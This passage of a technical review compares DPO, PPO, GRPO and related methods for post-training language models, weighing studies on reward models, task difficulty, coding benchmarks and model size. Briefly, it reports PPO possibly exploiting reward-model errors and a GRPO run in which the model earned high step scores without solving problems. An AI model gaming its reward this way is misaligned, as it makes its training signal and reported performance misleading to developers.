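With a limited number of labels, a reward model has an advantage if the reward is simpler than the language model that would maximise it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, put this in terms of adjustable parameters. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of an answer, and that the logarithm of the language model's probability is a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, up to a constant for each prompt. With $n$ preference pairs and exact optimisation, the gap to the best possible reward contains a statistical error of about

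$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ with a reward model}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ with DPO}.$$

Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty holds them near the reference model, and that loss grows with $\beta$.

Suppose both models have 100 parameters and $\beta$ is 1. With 25 pairs, the errors are about 2 for the reward model and 4 for DPO. With 10,000 pairs, DPO has the smaller error, 0.01 compared with 0.1. These figures leave out unknown constants, and the conclusion about small datasets is less certain because the DPO bound holds only once $n$ is large enough. DPO's apparent advantage on large datasets also depends on keeping $\beta$ fixed, which leaves the loss from the KL penalty in place. If a developer balances the two losses by setting $\beta$ to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's error becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the formulas differ only in the number of parameters.

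Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no weighted sum can represent. The reward-model route then has an error that more data cannot remove. DPO can reduce its extra error by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows, if its language model can represent the best solution. This agrees with the third of the four cases that Shi and colleagues describe.

Shi and colleagues go further and claim a gap even when both models have the same number of parameters, $d$. They consider rewards that depend on only $k$ of the features, as a film rating might depend on a few qualities of the film. A reward model can exploit this simplicity. A language model trained with DPO can't, because the reference model's habits mix every feature into the probabilities it must learn. For a task with answers of two tokens, they prove errors of about

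$$\frac{k \log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so the reward model needs roughly a fourteenth as many pairs as DPO. But this result requires a method that searches for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical and isn't how developers train reward models. For a practical method, the theorem guarantees only an error of about $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. The proof that DPO must do badly applies only once $n$ reaches about $d^2$, or a million pairs here, where the practical method's guaranteed error is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO.

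Their experiment is better evidence for ordinary training. They trained GPT-2 large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, either with DPO or as a reward model with a single output. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model did increasingly better than DPO's implied reward. This happened with both sets of labels they tried, one marking the better answer and the other the safer one.

### Which reward ranks answers better

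Tang and colleagues had already measured something similar when comparing online and offline training. Their separate preference models reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while offline-trained language models of the same size peaked near 70%. The preference models were also more accurate on new pairs from the online run, although their accuracy fell as the answers moved away from the original data.

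The comparison was uneven because a preference model reads both answers together, so Tang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a reward model that scores one answer at a time.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They used the same starting language models, UltraFeedback pairs and loss throughout, and changed only how the reward was computed. It came either from an added output layer, as in PPO's reward model, or from the log-ratio, as in DPO. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each.

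The models with an output layer were usually more accurate on new UltraFeedback pairs, and on the same pairs with the answers paraphrased or translated. On pairs from mathematics and code, the log-ratio did as well or better. The separate reward model therefore generalized better to new wording, but not to new subjects.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to what each reward depends on. An output layer computes the reward from the model's internal summary of the whole answer, which is often similar for two answers with the same meaning. A log-ratio is computed from the probabilities of the particular words, so training that raises the reward of "the total is nine" may not raise the reward of "altogether that makes 9", and can even lower it.

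They also tested another explanation, that DPO's reward is less accurate because DPO has to teach a model to write good answers as well as recognise them. Their counterexample is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained with the DPO loss, picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, against 98.0% for a model with an output layer, even though the DPO-trained model never produced a valid route when asked to.

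A DPO-trained model can rank answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one. To score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, it needs to make correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as they were before training. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the probability of a correct answer might rise from one in a billion to less than three in a billion.

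This helps explain why Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a language model ranked the dataset's pairs and how good its answers were. They measured the language model's own ranking accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether PPO would produce better answers with a more accurate separate reward model.

### Larger reward models

Ivison and colleagues tested this by running PPO on the same 13-billion-parameter model with four reward models. The reward models had either 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of six datasets. The researchers also scored the reward models directly on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first.

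| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K after PPO | Average of all benchmarks after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the GSM8K score by five points but the overall average by only 0.6, which is about the same as the half-point gap between two runs of the same set-up. Even the GSM8K gain is uncertain. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 problems. If so, a five-point gain is only ten more problems solved.

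RewardBench scores predicted PPO's results poorly. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mixture scored almost 19 points higher than the one trained on UltraFeedback, yet PPO did slightly worse with it. Ivison and colleagues also sampled 16 answers per prompt and had each reward model pick the best. All three improved reward models picked better answers than the small UltraFeedback one, but only the large UltraFeedback model improved PPO's overall result. Picking from 16 answers that the starting model wrote is easier than guiding a model that keeps changing, and PPO may exploit errors in the reward model that the simpler tests miss.

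A larger reward model did help in a second experiment. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average from 64.9 to 65.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. This roughly doubled PPO's lead over DPO, but the lead was still under two points. The larger reward model also tolerated weaker KL penalties in the main experiment, so it may make PPO easier to tune.

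### Prompts without labels

A reward model can also score answers to prompts that have no preference pairs. Ordinary DPO can't use such prompts. A developer can therefore use PPO to train a particular skill by collecting prompts that exercise it, without paying anyone to compare answers to them.

Ivison and colleagues tried this with 20,000 prompts from each of three sources: GSM8K's training questions, mathematics questions from various datasets, and a random sample of UltraFeedback. The starting model solved 46% of the GSM8K test problems. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the GSM8K training questions raised this to 62%. Most of the gain didn't depend on the targeted prompts, because the best run on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts reached 58%. The targeted questions also came from the same source as the test, so they matched it about as closely as a developer could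 hope for.

Smaller reward models worked poorly on unfamiliar questions. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with either set of mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. Even the large UltraFeedback reward model did poorly on the general mathematics questions. Unlabelled prompts are useful only if the reward model can judge the answers to them, and it still learns to do that from the labelled pairs.

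Adding mathematics and coding prompts didn't help a general-purpose model. Ivison and colleagues mixed them with UltraFeedback prompts, keeping the total at about 61,000. The overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models, and neither mathematics nor coding improved consistently.

With Llama 3 8B the damage was much greater. The reasoning score, which combines GSM8K with a set of harder puzzles, was 60.8 after PPO with ordinary prompts and the large reward model. With the mixed prompts it was 40.6, far below the model's 58.6 before PPO. The coding score dropped from 55.0 to 48.2, although the new prompts were meant to improve both skills. Ivison and colleagues don't explain the drop. The reward model was built on the older Llama 2 and trained only on UltraFeedback, so it may have misjudged the newer model's answers to these questions, but with only one run, we can't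 rule out that PPO simply became unstable.

Developers can also use a reward model to label new answers for iterative DPO, so training on unlabelled prompts doesn't require PPO. They would still face the same problem with questions whose answers the reward model can't score accurately.

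## Does DPO do better on simpler tasks?

People who repeat the rule of thumb usually recommend DPO for summaries, sentiment and chat, and PPO for mathematics and code. Clarifai's *DPO vs PPO for LLMs* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for training and running models, gives much the same advice, but this is evidence of little more than that the rule circulates. The guide refers to an unnamed 2024 study in which PPO did better on code while DPO did about as well on summarisation and dialogue. The code result matches Xu and colleagues' study, but they ran no summarisation experiment, and PPO did better in their dialogue tests.

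The survey *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2024) gives a different version of the rule, in which PPO performs better on complex tasks and DPO suits developers with limited resources. This version favors DPO because it needs fewer resources, and doesn't imply that DPO gives better results on simple tasks.

The claim that DPO does better on simple tasks can mean that DPO wins, that the two methods tie, or only that PPO's lead is smaller than on hard tasks. If DPO wins, even a developer with unlimited compute should use it. A tie still favours DPO because it takes less compute. If PPO keeps a smaller lead, the developer has to decide whether the gain is worth the extra work. The evidence that DPO wins outright comes mostly from the original 2023 experiments on film reviews and Reddit summaries, where PPO may have been some way below its best. In later comparisons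 on chat, PPO usually has a small lead or the two perform about equally.

### Programming contests

The largest gap between the methods is on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues used the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama and scored it with 10@1k, which allows ten submissions per problem from 1,000 samples. They chose the ten using the few public tests in the problem description, then used hidden tests to check whether any of them was correct.

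| Training | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

This result is weaker support for the rule than it first appears, because we can't use it to judge how well a working DPO model copes with hard problems. The starting model solved 15% of the problems, so a score of zero means that training broke it. Xu and colleagues report that after one pass over the data, the DPO model was writing many meaningless fragments of code.

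The two methods also learned from different programs. PPO received its reward from running programs the model had just written, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, which the model might never have written itself. Iterative DPO is the fairer comparison because its labels also came from test results. Its score is evidence against DPO on this task, though the way the developers built the pairs may partly explain it.

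The metric affects the size of the gap as well. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 2% chance in ten. 10@1k therefore credits a model for wide search, which few users of a coding assistant would pay for. In their tests of PPO's settings, Xu and colleagues also counted problems solved within ten and within 1,000 attempts:

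| Training | Solved within 10 attempts | Solved within 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| PPO with all three techniques | 6.8% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO solved nearly five times as many problems as the SFT model in ten attempts, but about a third fewer in 1,000 attempts. It had probably learned to concentrate on a narrower set of programs, which helps when there are few attempts but hurts when there are many. So which model does better can depend on the number of attempts, even on the same task.

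It is also unclear how to measure whether task difficulty affects the gap between DPO and PPO. On APPS, PPO's lead over iterative DPO was largest in percentage points on the easiest problems but largest as a ratio on the hardest.

### Reasoning, coding and truthfulness on equal data

The comparison by Ivison and colleagues is a cleaner test. Averaged over five preference datasets, PPO led by 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on coding, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The averages hide a lot of variation, as the difference between PPO's score and DPO's on each dataset shows:

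| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +0.1 |

Much of the pattern comes from the Nectar dataset. Without it, PPO leads on average by 0.3 points on reasoning and 2.0 on coding, and trails by 1.1 on truthfulness. Coding is the only one of these skills on which PPO led with every dataset.

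The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding. PPO raised this to 46.4 on average and DPO lowered it to 43.5, so more than half of the gap between them comes from DPO making the model worse. Most of the preference pairs were about general questions and conversation, while the tests were short programming exercises. The experiment therefore mainly shows that PPO preserved an existing skill better than DPO while training the model for something else. It leaves open whether PPO is also better for teaching programming.

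Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to write out their working on mathematics problems, even without worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that this may explain PPO's gain on reasoning. If so, the advantage would be smaller for modern reasoning models, which already work through problems at length before answering.

The results for chat contradict the rule. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO models beat DPO models by an average of 3.4 points. The instruction-following column is close to zero because it also includes other tests. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, PPO led by 0.8 points on reasoning, 0.3 on coding and 5.6 on instruction following. Both methods left the model slightly worse at reasoning and coding than it was after SFT. This is only one run per method, but PPO's advantage came almost entirely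 from instruction following, where DPO is supposed to do well.

Truthfulness doesn't fit a scale from simple to hard. The benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and nobody has shown that this is easier than writing a short function.

### Does summarisation favour offline training?

Tang and colleagues ran the same loss online and offline on four tasks. Online training had a larger lead on summarisation and helpfulness than on Chatbot Arena votes and harmlessness. Summarisation is arguably the simplest of the four, with short outputs and one fixed format. This doesn't fit the idea that simple tasks favour DPO because a fixed dataset is enough for them, since online training should then help least on the simplest tasks.

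However, all four tasks rely on preferences, and none involves mathematics or code. The result is evidence against one explanation of the rule, but weaker evidence about how DPO and PPO compare on any particular task.

Task difficulty may predict DPO's success less well than how far the best answers are from what the starting model already writes. In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, fresh samples helped a lot when the reward favoured unusually short answers and hardly at all when it favoured the usual length, though both tasks are simple to describe. The same idea fits CodeContests, where the SFT model rarely produced good answers, solving fewer than 1% of problems within ten attempts. If the idea is right, a developer could choose between DPO and PPO by sampling from the starting model and checking how often it already succeeds, but nobody seems to have tested this rule.

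### A tie on counting

A simple task can also produce a tie that means very little. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested whether a model's counting accuracy depends on what it is counting, which it shouldn't. Models were given a list of items separated by vertical bars and asked how many there were. The items were addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols, with no duplicates and nothing to ignore. For leading models tested, accuracy varied by more than 40 points between types of item.

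To see how training affects this, they took six of the 13-billion-parameter models that Ivison and colleagues had trained on Stack Exchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar, three with DPO and three with PPO.

| Preference data | Counting, DPO | Counting, PPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT model) | 22% | 22% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Stack Exchange | 20% | 20% | 44.9% | 45.9% |
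| HH-RLHF | 21% | 20% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Nectar | 20% | 21% | 43.8% | 46.1% |

The methods tied on counting, but neither changed the model's accuracy. The preference data contained no counting examples, so the tie doesn't show which method would teach counting better. Counting is also simple for people but not for these models, which got about four in five answers wrong.

There were larger gaps for some individual item types. After training on HH-RLHF, the DPO model counted phone numbers correctly 30% of the time and the PPO model 23%, but on Nectar the PPO model was ahead by four points. With only 20 questions for each combination of item type and list length, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that this weakness depends on the data and not on the training method.

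On GSM8K, PPO beat DPO with all three datasets, by 1.0 to 2.4 points. The test has 1,319 problems, so PPO solved 13 to 31 more of them. Any one of these leads could be luck. They agree with the small reasoning advantage that Ivison and colleagues reported, which is expected because the models are the same.

### What verifiable rewards changed

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models for mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, which has changed the methods researchers compare. Many developers have also switched from PPO to GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the reasoning model that did most to spread this approach, compares the two methods on competition mathematics using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the usual default, but came close with $\lambda = 1$. GRPO's practical advantage was thus that it had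 one fewer sensitive setting to tune.

Other results also show PPO and GRPO performing similarly. *SPPO* (2026) compares them on five mathematics benchmarks, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.1% with PPO and 47.1% with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.4% and 57.4%. PPO scored higher on only one benchmark, with the larger model. For tasks like these, the choice is now largely between GRPO and DPO rather than between PPO and DPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a study of training for reasoning, doesn't include DPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, not of DPO.

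GRPO and iterative DPO can make similar updates. Suppose GRPO samples two answers to a problem and only one is correct. The rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update pushes the probability of the correct answer up and that of the wrong one down with equal strength. Iterative DPO on the same two answers pushes in the same directions, but multiplies both pushes by a weight that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair. If both answers are right or both are wrong, GRPO's advantages are zero and DPO has no pair to learn from.

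With larger groups the methods differ more, and GRPO usually generates new answers more often. Still, the example suggests that either method can use a checker. Much of the recent literature rules out DPO by argument rather than by experiment. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards programs for running fast on a real machine, rejects DPO because it needs a dataset collected in advance. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) argues similarly that a mathematical answer is either right or wrong but can be reached by many lines of reasoning, so the model has to explore. These are fair objections to offline DPO, but they don't apply to iterative DPO, which could use the same timings or correct answers to label new pairs.

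DPO is also often applied to code without checking the programs. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes DPO variants such as CodeDPO and Focused-DPO, which learn from pairs the model generates without execution feedback, from reinforcement learning that rewards a program based on what happens when it runs. Comparing the two tests the effect of running the code as much as the effect of the algorithm. The same problem affects agent tasks, where a model acts over several turns and receives feedback from its environment. Controlled comparisons with DPO seem scarcer there than for mathematics and code.

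### A controlled comparison on code

In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used results from running programs to train Qwen 2.5 Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write correct and fast code. They trained it with DPO, GRPO and RLOO, but didn't test PPO. For DPO, they paired some correct programs with incorrect ones and some faster programs with slower ones. For GRPO and RLOO, a program that passed every test earned between 1 and 2 points depending on its speed, and a program that failed any test earned 0.

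EvalPerf is easier than Mercury, their other benchmark, which is drawn from the LeetCode practice site. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and a code efficiency score.

| Training | EvalPerf, solved | EvalPerf, efficiency | Mercury, solved | Mercury, efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.5% | 77.6 | 77.2% | 74.8 |
| SFT on the fastest correct programs | 79.2% | 77.9 | 83.2% | 66.4 |
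| DPO | 81.9% | 87.6 | 85.5% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 81.4% | 84.0 | 87.5% | 79.2 |
| RLOO | 82.5% | 82.0 | 89.9% | 76.0 |

This is the best support for the rule among recent experiments. On the easier problems, the three methods solved almost the same share, and DPO's code was the most efficient. On the harder ones, both online methods solved more problems than DPO and wrote more efficient code. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the supply of examples. Before training, the model solved 81% of the simpler training problems but only 63% of the harder ones, and they suspect that many of its correct programs for hard problems were slow, brute-force solutions. Offline methods can learn only from programs generated before training, whereas online methods can find faster programs during training and learn from them.

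The gap is less stable than the table suggests. When Feng and colleagues trained DPO only on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, it solved 87.2% of EvalPerf problems, more than either online method, and 87.1% on Mercury, about the same as GRPO. This DPO model had the advantage of being trained for one goal, correctness, instead of two. In another of their comparisons, a DPO model scored 76.7 for efficiency on Mercury, slightly above RLOO. GRPO and RLOO also differ as much in the share of Mercury problems solved as DPO and GRPO do. The remaining difference is RLOO's lead in correctness on the harder problems, about four points over the DPO model in the table.

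DPO followed by RLOO worked best, solving 84.3% of EvalPerf problems and 90.8% of Mercury problems, with efficiency scores of 88.8 and 79.0. DPO first made the model more accurate, so RLOO could then mainly improve the speed of its code. Ai2 uses the same order for its open models, and the DPO stage improved their results in mathematics. DPO can therefore improve a model on hard, checkable tasks, though reinforcement learning can improve it further.

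### Preferences between reasoning steps

DPO normally compares whole answers, which is a crude signal for a mathematical solution thousands of tokens long. A wrong answer may contain one mistake and many good steps, and the loss lowers the probability of the good steps along with the mistake. Step-DPO instead compares two versions of a single step with the same preceding text. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports notable gains from Step-DPO on word problems, but also lists weak generalisation to unfamiliar data among DPO's limits.

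The hard part is deciding which step is better. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, do this by trying out the consequences. From a partial solution, the model writes two candidate next steps. A second model, often a smaller and faster one, then continues the solution from there several times, and a checker marks the final answers. In the simplest case the estimated chance of success, $\hat g$, is the share of continuations that end correctly. Xiong and colleagues keep the pair only if

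$$\log \hat g(y_w) - \log \hat g(y_l) > 0.4,$$

which means that the better step must be about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a correct answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after one step and three of eight after the other, the difference is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the pair goes into the training data. With six and five successes, it is only 0.18 and they discard it. They repeat the whole process in rounds, each with about 3,000 prompts and with steps from the latest model.

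They report higher accuracy than supervised distillation and strong reinforcement learning and preference-training baselines on mathematics, science and logic, using models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The improvement isn't due to Step-DPO alone, because they also split the model into a planner, which describes the next step, and an executor, which carries it out. The baselines had no such split. The method also differs a lot from the DPO of 2023, because it samples heavily in every round and relies on a verifiable reward.

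Step-level feedback doesn't always help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports an experiment that used GRPO to train a language model with a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. Accuracy fell by 36.5 percentage points to 4.3%, because the language model almost stopped marking its final answer in the required format. Adding a reward for correct answers didn't prevent the collapse. The language model could get high step scores without solving the problem. Xiong and colleagues instead label each step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer, so the labels still depend on checking final answers.

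Offline DPO also has some support on mathematics. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with misleading shortcuts, such as a surface feature that happened to go with the right answer. They found that DPO and a related method could be relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, while SFT held up better on tasks with a long context, such as answering questions about a document. They didn't test PPO or GRPO, so this shows only that DPO doesn't always do badly on mathematics.

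## Does model size change the result?

Under the rule of thumb, developers should also choose DPO for small models. If size itself mattered, PPO's lead would shrink or reverse in small models and grow in large ones. Meta's choice of DPO for Llama 3, which has up to 405 billion parameters, doesn't fit this pattern. But such choices depend on budgets as well as quality, and Meta chose DPO partly to save compute. Isolating the effect of size requires training several models from one family on the same task with both methods. The programming experiments by Xu and colleagues come closest to this.

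### Programming at three sizes

The experiment used CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, trained on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each model went through SFT and then either iterative DPO or PPO. Feedback came only from test cases, so there was no reward model. The table gives the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts, with the gaps in percentage points.

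| CodeLlama | Prompted with examples | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO | PPO's gain over SFT | PPO's lead over iterative DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 10.8% | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% | −0.6 | 8.5 |
| 13B | 23.7% | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% | +2.7 | 3.4 |
| 34B | 32.8% | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% | +5.8 | 10.2 |

PPO's gain over SFT grew with model size, including on the interview-level and competition-level problems. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were −0.2, +2.8 and +7.9 points on the interview-level problems and −0.4, +1.0 and +5.2 points on the competition-level ones. On the introductory problems, PPO's lead over iterative DPO did not grow steadily with size and was smallest at 13 billion parameters.

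These results only half match the rule. PPO helped more in the large model, but DPO was not the better choice in the small one. At 7 billion parameters, iterative DPO scored nine points below SFT and PPO scored about the same as SFT, so stopping after SFT was best. All of the improvement at that size came from SFT, which scored 19.2 points above the pretrained model prompted with examples. At 34 billion, SFT and PPO each added 5.8 points.

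It is unclear why PPO did so little for the smallest model. Part of the reason may be that PPO can only reinforce correct programs if the model sometimes writes them, and a weak model seldom does. That can't be the whole reason, because the two SFT models started from fairly similar scores on the interview-level problems, 7.8% at 7 billion parameters and 10.1% at 34 billion, yet PPO added nothing to the first and almost eight points to the second. Tuning may be another reason. Xu and colleagues tested their three PPO techniques for code on the 34-billion-parameter model and a range of batch sizes on the 13-billion one, but they report no such tests at 7 billion.

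DPO's results are just as hard to interpret. The runs at every size used the same learning rate (which sets how large each update is) and the same $\beta$ of 0.1, and only the batch size varied. Other values of $\beta$ were also tested at 13 billion parameters. For $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, DPO solved 12.0% to 12.6% of problems and PPO solved 14.1% to 15.1%, averaged over all three difficulty levels. A poor choice of $\beta$ therefore doesn't explain DPO's deficit at that size, but nobody tested other learning rates there, or other values of either setting at the other two sizes.

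The training pairs also changed with model size. A weaker model more often fails to write any correct program, so its chosen answer has to come from the dataset. The smallest model therefore probably learned from more programs it would never have written. This is consistent with its nine-point loss, but it doesn't explain why DPO hurt performance more at 34 billion parameters than at 13 billion.

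Comparisons on preference data don't show a trend either. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback was about the same with an 8-billion-parameter model as with a 13-billion one, though the models came from different generations. Sinha and colleagues found that the two methods tied on average across three models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, but they used a different benchmark.

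### Offline and online training in larger models

Tang and colleagues tested whether a larger language model would remove the advantage of training on fresh samples. This seemed possible because large models sometimes handle problems that small ones can't. They compared online and offline IPO again using models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, in addition to the original 770 million. They kept the preference model that labels new answers at 770 million.

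For each model size, the study estimated a method's best achievable performance as the 90th percentile of win rates across all its runs, then divided that by the online method's figure. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as the models grew, but the results don't show whether it would close or level off. Results on the Chatbot Arena votes were less clear, with the two kinds of training performing about equally at 3 billion parameters.

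With a larger model, offline training on the shuffled data from an online run caught up much faster on two of the three tasks. Larger models therefore evidently depend less on being trained on each answer at the right stage.

If these results apply to DPO and PPO, they count against the rule, because offline training was weakest in the smallest model. However, the preference model stayed small while the language models grew, and its mistakes limit how good online training can get, which may partly explain why the gap narrowed. Tang and colleagues expect a larger preference model to raise the online peak and widen the gap again.

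Model size was also not the only difference, because the larger models were trained with smaller batches and for less time to save compute. The batch size was 32 pairs for the smallest model, 16 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 8 for the 11-billion one. The smallest model had three to four passes over the SFT data, the middle one about one, and the largest about half.

### The best DPO settings move with size

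The most detailed study of DPO at different model sizes is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026). Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. Every model went through the same SFT stage, then DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs that Ai2 had released with Olmo 3. They evaluated the models on four chat benchmarks judged by a language model and seven benchmarks scored by a program, such as GSM8K and IFEval.

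The table shows the best setting they found for each size. Each entry gives the learning rate in millionths, with $\beta$ in brackets.

| Qwen3 model | Best on all 11 benchmarks | Best on chat | Best on program-scored benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4 (0.01) | 8 (0.01) | 4 (0.04) |
| 1.7B | 8 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) | 8 (0.01) |
| 4B | 2 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 2 (0.01) |
| 8B | 1 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 4 (0.01) |
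| 14B | 0.4 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |

Across all benchmarks combined, the best learning rate fell twentyfold as model size grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On the program-scored benchmarks it hardly fell at all, so even the trend depends on what the developer wants from the model. Several of the best learning rates were at the edge of the range that Mahadik and colleagues tried, so the true optima may lie outside it.

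The very low $\beta$ may help explain why the learning rate matters so much. A gap of 5 between the log-ratios of the two answers lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.474 with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 0.668 with $\beta = 0.01$, so the pair keeps almost all of its original influence on the gradient. The loss then does little to stop the model from moving away from the reference, and how far it moves depends mostly on the size and number of the updates.

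At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings in one grid of 16 were about 295 Elo points apart, a gap at which the best model would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. Mahadik and colleagues applied Elo, a rating scale from chess, to a judge model's verdicts. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, while the worst settings produced a model rated below the SFT model. For rough comparison, human judges in the dialogue experiment by Xu and colleagues preferred PPO to DPO in 61% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which corresponds to about 75 points.

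### When a setting should not be transferred

Mahadik and colleagues tested the same grid of nine settings on all five Qwen3 models, so they could check whether the same settings did well at each size. They compared the models using rank correlation, which is 1 if the settings rank in the same order for two models and −1 if the order is reversed. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings were similar for the 0.6 and 1.7 billion-parameter models (0.70) and among the three larger models (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between a model in the smaller group and one in the larger group was negative.

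Of the nine settings, a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.01$ had the best overall score at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but was almost the worst at 4 billion. If an experimenter tuned DPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and kept that setting to compare DPO with PPO at 1.7 and 4 billion, DPO would probably look good in the smaller model and poor in the larger one. The rule predicts the same pattern, but here the cause would be the learning rate.

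The setting did very badly in some large models but not all. At 8 billion parameters, it fell short of the best setting by less than a third of the gap between the best and worst settings, so a developer can't predict from the difference in model size how much performance a transfer will lose.

Model family and data matter as well. At similar sizes, settings that suited Qwen3 often didn't suit Llama. The rankings of settings agreed for the smallest pair (0.6 and 1 billion parameters), but the correlation was −0.67 between the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 3-billion Llama 3.2, and −0.40 between the two 8-billion models. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced the preference data with UltraFeedback, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other at 8 and 14 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is much smaller, so one pass took about 469 updates instead of 2,031. That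 may be why higher learning rates did better on it, although the answers in the two datasets also differ.

These results weaken any comparison that uses one DPO setting at every size. The APPS experiment, for example, kept a single learning rate from 7 to 34 billion parameters, and poorly matched settings could have produced PPO's uneven lead of 8.5, 3.4 and 10.2 points. Ivison and colleagues likewise reused their 13-billion-parameter settings for Llama 3 8B. The direction of the error is unknown, because the Qwen3 runs used different data and a much lower $\beta$. PPO's learning rate presumably needs adjusting with size too, but the 2026 study tested only DPO.

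A developer can avoid a full search at each size. After about 600 of the 2,031 updates, the ranking of the settings already resembled the final one, with correlations from 0.63 at 14 billion parameters to 0.90 at 1.7 billion. Choosing the setting with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs gave, on average, one about halfway between the best and the worst, and for chat at 0.6 billion parameters it gave the worst one. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

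### Models under 2 billion parameters

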